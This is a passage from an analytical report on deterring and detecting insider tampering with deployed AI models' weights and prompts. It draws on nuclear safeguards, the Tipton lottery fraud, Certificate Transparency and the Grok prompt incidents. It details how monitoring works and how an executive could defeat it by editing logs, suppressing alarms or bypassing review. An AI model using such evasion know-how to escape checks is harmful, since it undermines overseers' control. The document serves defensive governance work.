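The chat assistant from the last section gives 10 million answers a day. If the company decides that 100 altered answers in a day would be serious, and wants a 90% chance of catching at least one, it has to recompute about one answer in 44. Based on Karvonen and colleagues' estimate of the cost of checking, this would add less than 1% to its computing bill. But if 0.1% of checks raised a false alarm, the company would get about 230 false alarms a day, so it would need an automatic second check before involving staff.

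The time limit determines how often to hash the weights in memory. The next table assumes random checks of every affected machine and an immediate response. The 30% column gives the rate that deterred the insider above, and the 90% column gives the IAEA's high level.

| Time the attacker needs | Average gap for a 30% chance | Average gap for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 2.8 hours | 26 minutes |
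| One day | 2.8 days | 10 hours |
| One week | 20 days | 3 days |
| 30 days | 84 days | 13 days |

A company should set these limits separately for each use. A slight political bias might take a month to influence many people, whereas a coding model could put a serious flaw into a customer's software on its first day.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nobody can make a bomb from a few grams of nuclear material. Tampering with weights has no similar minimum, since Microsoft's researchers planted a backdoor by changing very little of a model. The company therefore has to define its quantity by the harm done, not by how many weights have changed.

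Nuclear inspectors also have time that a company may not have. Even a well-prepared state needs days to shape plutonium, but an altered model can give its first harmful answer as soon as a machine loads it. The IAEA's targets were already a compromise, since its 2001 goal for unused plutonium was detection within a month, even though plutonium metal could become weapon parts in 7 to 10 days.

Companies have one clear advantage over nuclear inspectors because a hash either matches or doesn't. Inspectors at a plant that handles nuclear powders and liquids have to decide whether a small shortage is theft or measurement error.

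The IAEA can identify who is responsible for a violation more easily than an AI company can. If plutonium is missing from a state's reactor, that state has to explain it. When a company finds altered weights, the culprit could be any of several employees or an intruder using one of their accounts, which reduces the expected penalty for each of them. The IAEA is also an outside body with treaty rights, while a company's inspectors usually work for the people they inspect.

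Until the 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on the sites that states had declared. It then discovered undeclared material and activities elsewhere in some of those states and had to widen its inspections. A company with an incomplete inventory of its machines could similarly miss tampering on the ones it hasn't listed.

We can't tell from the IAEA's record how well detection deters. For 2024 the agency concluded that safeguarded material in India, Israel and Pakistan had remained in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. But most states might never have wanted to divert anything, and the IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". Its experience does show that an organisation can turn a vague aim of early detection into quantities, deadlines and schedules, and keep to them for decades. But the IAEA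 says its funding has not kept pace with demand, so even a well-established inspector can come under pressure to do less.

### Warnings and decoys

An announced inspection rate can deter only attackers who read the announcement and believe it. Maimon, Alper and colleagues tested warnings more directly in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), using computers set up purely for intruders to attack. After someone broke in, some of the computers displayed a warning and others did not. The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502.

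The warning shortened intrusions, but it did not reduce their number or make intruders leave at once. Its effect on repeated intrusions was weaker on computers with a lot of bandwidth, perhaps because those machines were more useful to the intruders.

Shorter intrusions would hinder a tamperer who needs hours to study a system, but not one who only has to replace a file. The intruders also saw the warning only after breaking in, so the experiment can't show how many people a public announcement would have kept away. David Maimon told START, a research centre that helped fund the work, that the result does not extend to government and financial networks, which attract more sophisticated hackers. The same is probably true of AI companies. Their employees, unlike anonymous intruders, have jobs to lose, so the workplace audit experiments are a better guide to how they respond.

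The Tularosa study tested how decoys, fake machines that exist only to mislead or expose intruders, affect attackers. According to slides for *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, 138 professional penetration testers, who break into clients' networks to find weaknesses, spent a full day attacking a test network. In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues explain that they varied both whether the network contained decoys and whether they told the attackers about deception. This makes it possible to separate the effect of decoys from the effect of knowing about them.

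Pilot studies suggest that merely believing deception is present makes attackers less successful. A review from the US National Security Agency's journal, reposted as Acalvio's *The Next Wave*, reports that attackers in a pilot spent more time on decoys than on real machines and often mistook real machines for decoys. Acalvio sells deception technology, so it had an interest in promoting these findings. *The Moonraker Study*, a controlled experiment by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, found that deception on individual computers prevented participants from completing a data-theft task and left them more confused.

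Announcing that decoys exist therefore needn't make them ineffective. It may even help, because an intruder then has to wonder whether the weights he has found are real. The testers had permission to attack and faced no punishment, though, so their behaviour can show that decoys slow skilled people down but not that fear of decoys would stop anyone from trying.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

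In the inspection game, the insider knows the inspection rate but not whether the next draw will trigger an inspection. A company can run most of its checks the same way, announcing the rate and keeping the result of each draw secret until the check happens.

| Subject | Publish | Keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | That checks include every machine, every system prompt and every load of weights | Which answers and machines come next |
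| Frequency | The minimum rate, with an outside auditor's confirmation | The times of random checks |
| Consequences | That every failed check leads to an investigation, and what penalties may follow | Details of open investigations |
| Methods | That the company uses hashes, recomputed answers and decoys | Exact tolerances, and which files are decoys |

Publishing a list of what the company inspects is useful only if the inspections have no large gaps. Otherwise the list could lead tamperers to whatever nobody checks, as the audits may have done in Olken's villages. Keeping the list secret would do little to help, because employees often know where the gaps are. The company should close them before it publishes anything.

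If employees believe the company inspects half the time and the true figure is 10%, announcing the true figure would encourage some of them to tamper. A false claim of 30% might deter tampering for a while, but the staff who run the inspections would know it was false, and some of them are among the people best placed to tamper. The company should first raise the rate above the level it estimates is needed to deter tampering, and then announce it.

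The consequences of tampering are the easiest thing to publish, since knowing the penalty doesn't help anyone avoid detection. A plain account of what happened after the last failed check, including how long the investigation took, is probably more persuasive than general threats.

### Measuring detection with planted changes

Real inspections miss some tampering, although the calculations so far have assumed that they find all of it. A company that inspects 40% of the time and finds 70% of the tampering when it does inspect will detect 28% overall, just below the threshold for the insider.

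An organisation can measure its true detection rate by planting harmless changes. For example, two authorised people could load an altered file on a machine that serves no users, or submit an unapproved system prompt for release. The staff who run the checks should not know when these tests will happen. The planners record whether and how quickly each change is detected, because a change found after the time limit counts as a miss.

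A few tests can be informative. The table shows the lowest detection rate that is still plausible if the staff catch every planted change. If the true rate were any lower, they would catch every change less than 5% of the time.

| Planted changes, all caught | Lowest plausible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |

Three successes in a row are enough to suggest that detection is above the insider's 29% threshold, but a company that wants to claim 90% needs 29. If it misses one of 30 planted changes, the lowest plausible rate is about 85%. These figures apply only to the kinds of change the company planted. Catching 29 swapped files doesn't show that it would catch small edits made to the weights before signing, or a change that affects one customer, so each needs its own tests.

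Planted changes also give reviewers practice. If real tampering is as rare as one case in 1,000, a reviewer could check alarms for an entire career without seeing a genuine one. Planting changes regularly gives reviewers a reason to take each alarm seriously, and may reveal that an approver signs whatever a colleague submits.

Staff may mistake a test for a real attack, as the Democratic National Committee did when its Michigan branch ran an exercise, or dismiss a real attack as a test. A tamperer who is caught might also claim that he was running a test. To prevent this, the planners can give a sealed description of each test to an outside auditor beforehand. Staff treat every alarm as real until the auditor confirms that it matches a description, and they keep investigating any change that doesn't match one.

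The company can then publish the results, including the misses. An employee who reads that colleagues caught 29 of last year's 30 planted changes within an hour learns more about his own chances of being caught than he could from any policy statement.

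## When the tamperer controls the monitoring

Publishing the results of tests that use planted changes may convince an engineer that his colleagues would catch him. But an executive may be able to exempt his own account from the checks, order someone to edit the log, dismiss the person investigating him or decide that nobody deserves punishment. A junior administrator who runs the logging system has some of these powers too.

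### Why executives are hard to deter

Banerjee and Aarne want executives to be scrutinized especially closely, and expect the temptation to tamper to be greatest after a sudden jump in what a company's models can do. A chief executive could then use the models to steer public policy in his own interest before anyone has written rules to prevent it. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous. Volkswagen is the closest parallel because its software made cars run cleaner in official tests than on the road.

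Executives also have reasons to be more cautious than engineers. They have more wealth and reputation to lose, and more people watch what they do. They usually need accomplices too, because few chief executives could retrain and deploy a model by themselves.

To weigh these points with the earlier formulas, suppose an executive would gain 1,000 from tampering and lose 3,000 if identified, ten times the figures for the ordinary insider. The attempt still costs 5, and the chance of attribution after detection is still 80%. The table adds his powers one at a time.

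| What the executive can do | Early detection needed | Late detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 29% | 41% |
| Edit logs, which halves the chance of attribution | 45% | 83% |
| Also cut the penalty to a third | 71% | None is enough |
| Also suppress half of all alarms | None is enough | None is enough |

The first row is almost the same as for the ordinary insider, so having more to lose roughly cancels out having more to gain. This executive is hard to deter because he controls the response. In the last row, even perfect checks would not deter him, because he would learn of half the alarms before anyone else and suppress them.

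Accomplices can restore some of the tamperer's risk of being caught, because one of them could report him to somebody outside the company without going through anything he controls. The next table shows the chance that at least one accomplice reports him.

| Accomplices | If each has a 10% chance of reporting | If each has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 27% | 49% |
| 5 | 41% | 67% |
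| 10 | 65% | 89% |

These figures assume that the accomplices decide independently. In practice an executive would choose people he trusts, and each may keep quiet because the others do. He may also need fewer of them as AI systems take over more of the research.

### The lottery's security director

Eddie Tipton was the information-security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, an Iowa non-profit that runs games such as Powerball for state lotteries. He also built software for the computers that drew winning numbers. He altered it so that he could predict the result on a few evenings a year, and relatives and friends helped him collect the winnings. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a 25-year sentence, but later sued, saying he had pleaded guilty under pressure.

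An outside firm had certified the software. According to special agent Freymiller's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), the association submitted its code for external verification before Wisconsin used a new machine. A consultant later found that a file on Wisconsin's machines differed from the version in the submitted code. An investigator stated in an affidavit, reported in the Inquirer's *Code let lottery vendor predict winning numbers, police say*, that the change was made after the audit.

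So the certificate could have been accurate and still have offered no protection. Such findings are narrow. For example, the *Certificate of Integrity* that the testing laboratory GLI issued for an unrelated company's generator relies on statistical tests and a reading of the source code, and its findings cover only the components examined. Synopsys, which reviews gambling software, says that reading source code can't prove that the program on the machine was built from that code.

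Another account comes from Robert Rhodes, a friend of Tipton's who collected one of the prizes. He told investigators that Tipton had described getting the altered file past the auditor's comparison with the approved one. This is second-hand, and Rhodes was negotiating with prosecutors. But if it is true, a comparison took place and failed because Tipton had too much control over it. A modern hash would be much harder to match, provided that someone other than the suspect calculates it.

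Statistical tests had little chance of finding the change later. Freymiller's complaint lists four affected drawings of Wisconsin's Megabucks game between December 2007 and December 2010, a period with more than 300 drawings, and any single set of six numbers looks plausible. The consultant proved the tampering by recreating the conditions of the four drawings on the original machines, which produced the same numbers. A generator that had not been tampered with would have about a one in 14 million chance of repeating any one of those results.

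Police arrested Tipton in January 2015, just over nine years after his first rigged drawing, which was in Colorado in November 2005. Investigators linked him to six prizes. The lotteries paid five of them, about $2 million in total. They never paid the largest, a $16.5 million jackpot in Iowa, which The Gazette attributed to suspicions about the ticket.

Investigators in Texas had come close to exposing him much earlier, in 2006, when they heard that his brother Tommy, a judge, had $500,000 in cash. Tommy told them that he had won the Colorado lottery and asked a friend to collect the money so that his wife wouldn't find out. The investigators didn't know that Tommy's brother had written the program that drew the numbers, and they had no list of insiders to check the story against.

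### How he was caught

None of the technical checks exposed Tipton. Forgrave reports in *The Big Read* that the Iowa jackpot went unclaimed for most of a year. A Canadian lawyer then phoned with the ticket's serial number, but the clothes he described wearing didn't match the shop's video. Less than two hours before the deadline for claiming the prize, a Des Moines law firm presented the ticket on behalf of a trust. Iowa requires winners to give their names, and lottery staff wondered who would risk $16.5 million to stay anonymous.

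The investigation then stalled for more than two years. In October 2014 the police released the video, and several people in the lottery business recognised the buyer's voice. One worked for the Maine Lottery and remembered the voice because Tipton had once spent a week there auditing its security.

Iowa's rule about names achieved more than the certification had, because it denied Tipton the money. In the terms used earlier, detection came early for that prize and late for the other five. An executive who alters an AI model may never have to give his name or collect anything in public, because his reward could be a series of government decisions that happen to suit him.

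Tipton's accomplices did not report him during those nine years, which suggests that a 10% chance each may be too high when the tamperer picks his brother and his best friend. But they made the scheme less reliable. Rhodes said that in 2010 he felt they were tempting fate, so he played only some of the numbers he had been given and missed a second Wisconsin jackpot. After the police identified him, he agreed to cooperate. He received six months of house arrest, and Tipton served about five years in prison before parole.

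The delay nearly helped Tipton. In June 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court threw out his 2015 conviction (Laird, 2017, *Supreme Court's lottery ruling a lesson for Iowa law enforcement*). According to the legal research service Midpage (2017), the court ruled that the state had charged him with tampering too late and had not investigated diligently enough to earn an extension. The court sent the other charge back for retrial. Tipton still went to prison, under a plea agreement that covered the wider scheme. A company that finds tampering after several years may likewise discover that the law no longer allows the penalty it was counting on.

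### Records he can't reach

Most of the lottery's old machines had been wiped or destroyed by the time anyone wanted to examine them. Without them, Iowa prosecutors guessed incorrectly at how Tipton had done it. But Wisconsin had put its three machines in locked storage after retiring them in 2013. In October 2015 the state's lottery director said he had suspicions about only one drawing, according to CBS 58's *Wisconsin Lottery Investigating December 2007 Megabucks Lottery Draw*. Three months later, analysis of the stored machines had found four suspicious drawings.

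An AI company can arrange this kind of protection deliberately, starting by copying each log entry to storage run by another organisation as soon as a machine writes it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest write-once drives for training data, and these would suit logs too. They also want every release to have a record of who approved it, what testing took place and how the model is supposed to behave. An investigator could then compare the released model with the approver's stated intentions.

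An executive might still stop entries from reaching the outside custodian, so the custodian should treat a gap as an alarm. At Tipton's trial, prosecutors emphasized gaps in the camera recordings from a day nearly five years earlier, when he had access to the drawing machines. His lawyers blamed faulty cameras. Since the prosecutors were wrong about what he did that day, the lawyers may have been right. If an outsider had received an alert when the gaps occurred, someone could have inspected the cameras within hours.

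Signing keys need similar treatment, because two-person approval fails if both people take orders from the suspect. If an outside custodian holds one of the two shares of the signing key, an executive can't release a model just by telling his staff to sign it. The custodian would have to be available at night, and some releases would be delayed, but an emergency shutdown wouldn't need to wait for the custodian.

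The reference used to check the weights is the last thing to move outside the tamperer's control. An outsider needs only the hash of the approved weights to detect a swap, but needs a full copy to find out what changed, as the consultant in Wisconsin did. Each extra copy, however, increases the risk of theft. A reasonable compromise is to give the hash to several outsiders and keep one encrypted copy with a custodian who doesn't hold the key.

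Someone outside the suspect's control should record the hash when the evaluators finish testing, from the file they tested. Otherwise the company could send evaluators one model and register another, much as the lottery's certified code differed from the code on its machines.

### What public logs add

A log that anyone can read is harder to corrupt than a private custodian, who can be bribed or persuaded. The web already depends on such a log. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. In the past, an authority could issue a false certificate for a site with little risk that the site's owner would ever see it.

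Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed, makes such certificates visible. Authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs, and major browsers reject certificates without proof of logging. Each log hashes its entries, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes those pairs, and continues until one final hash covers every entry. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the final hash. To prove that a certificate is in a log of a million, the log's operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes. The operator could still try to show different logs to different people, so independent observers have to compare the final hashes they receive.

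The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but they let a site's owner find it. Google used them to discover that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. Symantec dismissed several employees. After outsiders found further problems, Google and Mozilla gradually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in their browsers, and Symantec sold its certificate business.

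Symantec controlled neither the evidence nor the punishment. The browser makers could make its certificates worthless without a court or Symantec's cooperation. An AI company has no exact equivalent of a browser maker. A large cloud provider or a defence ministry could refuse to use a model whose developer had broken the rules, but the developer would know that a leading model is harder to replace than a certificate.

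Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, uses a public log to block tampered servers as well as detect them. Apple publishes a log of the software that its servers may run, and a user's device asks a server for attestation before sending it anything. The device won't send a request to a server running software that isn't in the log, so if an administrator secretly altered a server's software, that server would stop receiving users' requests.

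An AI company could list the hashes of its weights and system prompts in the same way without revealing either. A senior executive could still order his staff to list a subverted model, and outsiders couldn't detect the subversion from the hash. But he would leave a permanent, dated public entry that investigators could compare with what evaluators had tested. He would also find it hard to give one finance ministry a special version, because everyone would see the extra entry.

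Apple's design has a weakness if the suspect is the executive, because Apple controls both the server and the software on the user's device that checks it. A bank or ministry that buys access to an AI model could avoid this weakness by running checking software written by someone else.

### Staff who report

Logs are no use against an executive who acts openly and claims to have a good reason. His staff may be the only people who can see that the reason is false. They can deter him only if they can report to someone he doesn't supervise, such as an independent board member or a regulator. They also need protection from dismissal, and contracts that don't forbid them to disclose what they saw.

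The lottery association's case shows that concerns raised only internally can stay hidden. In 2015 its security officers wrote a memo saying they lacked confidence in the way it generated numbers and recommending that it suspend some games. The memo became public only because a jackpot winner sued. That same year, an outsider was more useful to the prosecutors. A man in Texas read about Tipton's conviction in a local newspaper and phoned to ask whether they knew that Tipton's brother had also won a lottery.

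Protection should extend to people who have already helped with the tampering. An accomplice who expects the same sentence as the executive has little reason to come forward. Rhodes, by contrast, did much better by talking. If a company or prosecutor announces in advance that it will treat the first accomplice to come forward leniently, each accomplice has to worry that another will do so first. That worry could raise the 10% in the earlier table even if people are no more honest than before.

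Some reports will be mistaken or malicious. An engineer with a grudge might accuse his manager of a swap that never happened. Whoever receives the report can check it against the outside copy of the logs without asking the manager or telling him who complained.

### What an outside evaluator can see

Outside evaluators are useful against an executive only if he can't choose what they examine. Wisconsin learned a similar lesson about its lottery machines. A laboratory certified the replacements in 2014, and the next year a second firm searched the machines actually in use for suspicious files. A search like that might have exposed Tipton years earlier.

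An evaluator looking for a swapped model has to choose the machine and the time himself, receive that machine's attestation report and hashes directly, and compare them with a reference that the company can't alter. How often he checks also matters. The table assumes that the swap affects every machine and that each check works.

| Arrangement | Chance of seeing a one-day swap | Chance of seeing a 30-day swap |
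|---|---|---|
| Two-week audit at a random time of year | 4% | 12% |
| Random checks all year, once a week on average | 13% | 99% |

If the executive knows the dates of the annual audit, the value in the first row falls to zero, because he can restore the approved model beforehand. A log of every model load, held outside the company, would let even an annual auditor find a swap that ended months earlier.

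Two commitments from September 2026 could bring in such people. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works at the company all year could be the person described in the second row. But if the company only provides a copy of the model to test, the evaluator will see the approved version while users may be getting a different one.

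Six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House that month. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor who reads the company's procedures and interviews its managers could approve every procedure without detecting a swap. An auditor who asked for more might also lose the job, because the accord isn't legally binding. A law requiring audits would make it harder for an executive to cancel them, but the auditor would still need the right to examine machines in service.

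Evaluators need checking as well. Ronald Harris, whose job at the Nevada Gaming Control Board was to find flaws in gambling software, used his access to rig slot machines in the 1990s. His scheme was exposed after an accomplice tried to collect a large keno prize in Atlantic City. Giving two evaluators from different organisations the same evidence would make it harder for either to hide a problem or overlook one as a favour.

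Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and let employees use the models to check one another's work. No executive at a single company can switch off this check. The finance ministry official, for example, could give the same draft contract to two companies' assistants. If only one assistant overlooked a clause that favoured a particular supplier, it might be an ordinary mistake, but the same assistant overlooking such clauses in twenty contracts would give her reason to report it.

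## Responding to an alarm so that the threat is believed

Suppose the finance ministry official complains, and the company finds that the machines answering her use a system prompt nobody approved. If staff restore the approved prompt right away, her next answer will be sound, but they may erase the only evidence of who changed it. The tamperer would then gain nothing more from the change, but he would keep his job.

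### Saving the evidence before repairing the damage

The company can leave the affected machines switched on while it investigates, but stop sending them requests so that they don't serve more altered answers. Restarting a machine clears its memory, which would erase any change made only there, like those Eclypsium demonstrated. Staff should copy the memory, weights, prompt and local logs to storage that no suspect can reach, and record a hash of each copy so they can later prove that nobody has edited it.

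If the tampering affects every machine, the company can group the machines by the hash of what they are running and restore all but a few in each group. With 1,000 machines and three different wrong hashes, keeping two machines of each kind takes up 0.6% of capacity. Before restoring anything, staff should check the signature on the clean copy and replace any password or key the tamperer may have used, because otherwise the tamperer can repeat the swap within the hour.

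The company then has to find out which answers he affected, because restoring the model doesn't correct a contract that the official has already signed. If the last good check was an hour before the alarm, a service that gives 10 million answers a day has about 420,000 suspect answers. At the checking speed that Karvonen and colleagues estimated, recomputing them all would take as much computing as the service normally uses in 12 to 20 minutes. If the company hasn't kept the prompts, it can't recompute them and has to warn everyone who used the service during that hour.

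### From an account to a person

Logs usually record which account made a change, but not who was using the account. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack on a coding model in which Chinese operatives enter the company's systems with credentials stolen from several of its engineers. Investigators who looked only at the accounts would accuse those engineers.

Shared credentials cause the same problem without any theft. Suppose four administrators use one password, and no other evidence distinguishes them. If the company refuses to punish anyone on the evidence of a shared password, the chance of attribution is zero. In the earlier example, the chance of early detection needed to deter the insider rises from 28% to 95%, and late detection can't deter him. If the company picks one of the four to blame, it will be wrong three times out of four, and the guilty administrator runs no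 greater risk of punishment than his colleagues.

Even with individual accounts, investigators need evidence beyond which account was used to make a change. Suppose that the account's owner made the change in 70% of such cases. Suppose also that the connection comes from the owner's laptop in 90% of cases where he is guilty and 10% of cases where he isn't. Finding that it came from his laptop raises the probability of his guilt from 70% to about 95%, while finding that it came from another device lowers it to about 21%.

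The record of which device connected may exist only on the affected server. If so, an engineer who rebuilds that server to restore service will erase the record, and the probability that the account holder is responsible will stay at 70%. A company that dismisses people on that evidence will dismiss an innocent person three times in ten. While the company looks for more evidence, it can suspend the account's access, which protects the model and is easy to reverse.

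### What American law can threaten

Once a company has identified an employee responsible for tampering, it can dismiss and sue him, and prosecutors may charge him. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, and defines damage to include impairing the integrity of data. An intruder who replaces a model's weights easily fits this description.

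An employee whose job includes editing system prompts has a better defence, because his lawyer can argue that the company authorised him to make changes, whatever his motive. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who misused a database he was entitled to search had not exceeded his authorised access. That case was about obtaining information, not causing damage, so it doesn't settle the question that Banerjee and Aarne consider untested.

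A company can strengthen its position by setting precise limits on what each person may do. If every prompt needs a second approval before it goes into service, and the release system enforces that rule, an employee who gets round it will struggle to claim that he had permission. An administrator with standing permission to change anything could more easily claim this.

The Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to take, copy or alter a trade secret without permission for the benefit of a foreign government. But prosecutors have to prove that the accused intended or knew of that benefit. James Fondren's recruiter told him that his papers were for a friend in academia, and an engineer deceived in the same way could plead ignorance. The Act also probably wouldn't protect published weights, since they are no longer secret.

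These doubts weaken deterrence even if no case reaches court. Suppose the insider's sanction of 300 consists of 100 for losing his job and reputation and 200 for prison. If he expects only a one-in-four chance of conviction after the company identifies him, his expected sanction falls to 150. His threshold then rises from 28% to 43% for early detection and from 40% to 79% for late detection.

### Grok in February and May 2025

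xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has twice blamed employees for unauthorised changes to the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot. In February 2025, users of the social network X noticed that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could see this because xAI left the prompt open to users, as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

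Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. He described the employee as a recruit from OpenAI who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", but did not name the person or mention a penalty. Open prompts had exposed the change, and Babuschkin thought this showed that the system was working, but by his own account one employee had been able to make the change without approval.

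The second change took effect at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, television and video games. Aric Toler of the *New York Times* documented it the same day, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photo from a dog show and got a similar reply. She told the Associated Press that the replies made nearly identical points (Newsday, 2025). She concluded that someone had hard-coded them and mistakenly made them appear too often.

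xAI fixed the problem that day but took nearly two days from the change to explain it. By then someone had deleted Grok's replies from X. If xAI kept copies, its investigators lost nothing, but outsiders could no longer count the affected answers.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI said an employee had "circumvented" its review process for prompt changes. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI didn't say what had happened to those responsible. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

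Outsiders read the offending instruction in February and confirmed Grok's strange replies in May, but the claim that individual employees acted without permission comes from xAI. Grok's own explanations can't settle the matter because they conflicted. Some users got the reply that it had instructions to treat the alleged genocide as real, while CNBC got the reply that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea. A chatbot can generate a plausible but false account of its instructions, so investigators need the actual prompt and the log of who changed it.

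### What happened to the promised controls

Publishing the prompts did make some outside checks possible. The *New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions using prompts from different dates. By 11 July 2025, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

The published record of Grok's prompts turned out to be incomplete that same month. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed an instruction from Grok's prompt after the chatbot posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that some of the wording xAI blamed was missing from the history of its published prompts. xAI was publishing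 the prompts by hand, so he recommended publishing each one automatically when it goes into service.

xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, was that an update to code elsewhere in the system had altered Grok's behaviour. The missing wording may therefore have reached Grok by a route that the published prompts didn't cover. Prompts aren't the only way to steer a chatbot, either. Tests in April 2025 had found that Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that xAI might also be retraining the model or adjusting its outputs.

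The July failure shows that customers can't rely on published prompts alone to know what instructions a model is following. It's unclear from the failure whether the new review rule was working, because a reviewer can approve a bad change.

### What the next insider would conclude

An insider who read about the February incident would learn that one person could change the prompt, and that the company might accept good intentions as an explanation. He would learn from the May incident that someone could bypass the review, but also that the public notices absurd answers within a day. He would then have good reason to try something subtler, such as slightly slanting the answers on one subject.

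He would not learn of a penalty in either case. If he assumed there was none, early detection would need a 95% chance of success to deter him in the earlier example, and late detection could not deter him. xAI's staff may know more, since colleagues notice when someone is dismissed, but employees at other companies know only what they read. The two incidents were three months apart, which is consistent with weak deterrence, although two cases are too few to prove it.

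xAI also changed Grok's prompts deliberately, sometimes soon after Musk had complained about its answers. An employee might guess that the company would be lenient about an unauthorised change if the owner agreed with it. To prevent this, a company has to punish people for bypassing the review, whatever their change was meant to achieve.

### When a company has to report tampering

California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Unauthorised changes to weights count only if they result in death or bodily injury. New York's RAISE Act has the same condition in the amended text published by the New York State Senate. California's reporting duties start on 1 January 2026, according to a summary by the lawyers Gray and Noveroske. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amendment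 in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
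| When altered weights count | If death or bodily injury results | If death or bodily injury results | If they lead to a serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from establishing the incident or having reason to believe in it | Without undue delay |

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than the American ones. Besides death and serious harm to health, it includes serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

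The American definitions leave out most of the tampering a company has to worry about. Altering weights to favour one supplier in government contracts would cause no injury, so the company wouldn't have to report it on that ground. The two Grok incidents wouldn't count under this part of the definition either, because they involved prompts and it covers only weights. California also requires reports of harm from a "catastrophic risk", but defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a short list of causes.

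New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's main one, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) pointed out. The deadline may pass before investigators have identified a culprit, but a company can still meet it by describing what happened without accusing anyone. California asks for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, and lets the company amend its report later.

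The penalties for staying silent are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2% of revenue for any company it covers. New York uses the same revenue threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

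California's law may have more effect through the safety framework that large developers have to publish. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, including by its own staff. The law doesn't require the same for weights already in service, but a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so the state could enforce a promise there to investigate every altered prompt.

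### Silence or disclosure

A company that finds tampering has good reasons to keep quiet. Customers may leave, other attackers may learn which defences failed, and a state may find out which of its tools the company has discovered. The benefits of disclosure go largely to others. Suppose disclosure would cost a company 200 in lost business but prevent 50 in harm at each of ten companies, including itself. The industry would gain 300 overall, but the company would lose 150, so it has no incentive to disclose.

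Confidential reports don't solve this problem. Companies report to California through a private portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and SB 53 exempts those reports from public-records requests. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised annual summary. This could show potential tamperers that companies do catch people, but the law doesn't require the summary to include what happened to the culprits.

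Confidential sharing between companies is more useful against states. If one company passes on details of an intruder's software, others can search for it, and the state may lose access in several places at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies with an agreement to share information about unauthorised access to their models or manipulation of them, although Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of its use unclear. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to set up a centre where developers and security agencies can exchange such information.

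To deter insiders, a company needs to make the consequences of tampering known. It can tell affected users and the authorities first, then its staff, and publish an account once the investigation is complete. That account can include how long detection took, how the company identified the person and the penalty, without explaining how to repeat the attack. In the village and restaurant experiments, people behaved better when they expected someone to check on them. Neither experiment tested the effect of publicising one punished case, so the size of that benefit is uncertain.

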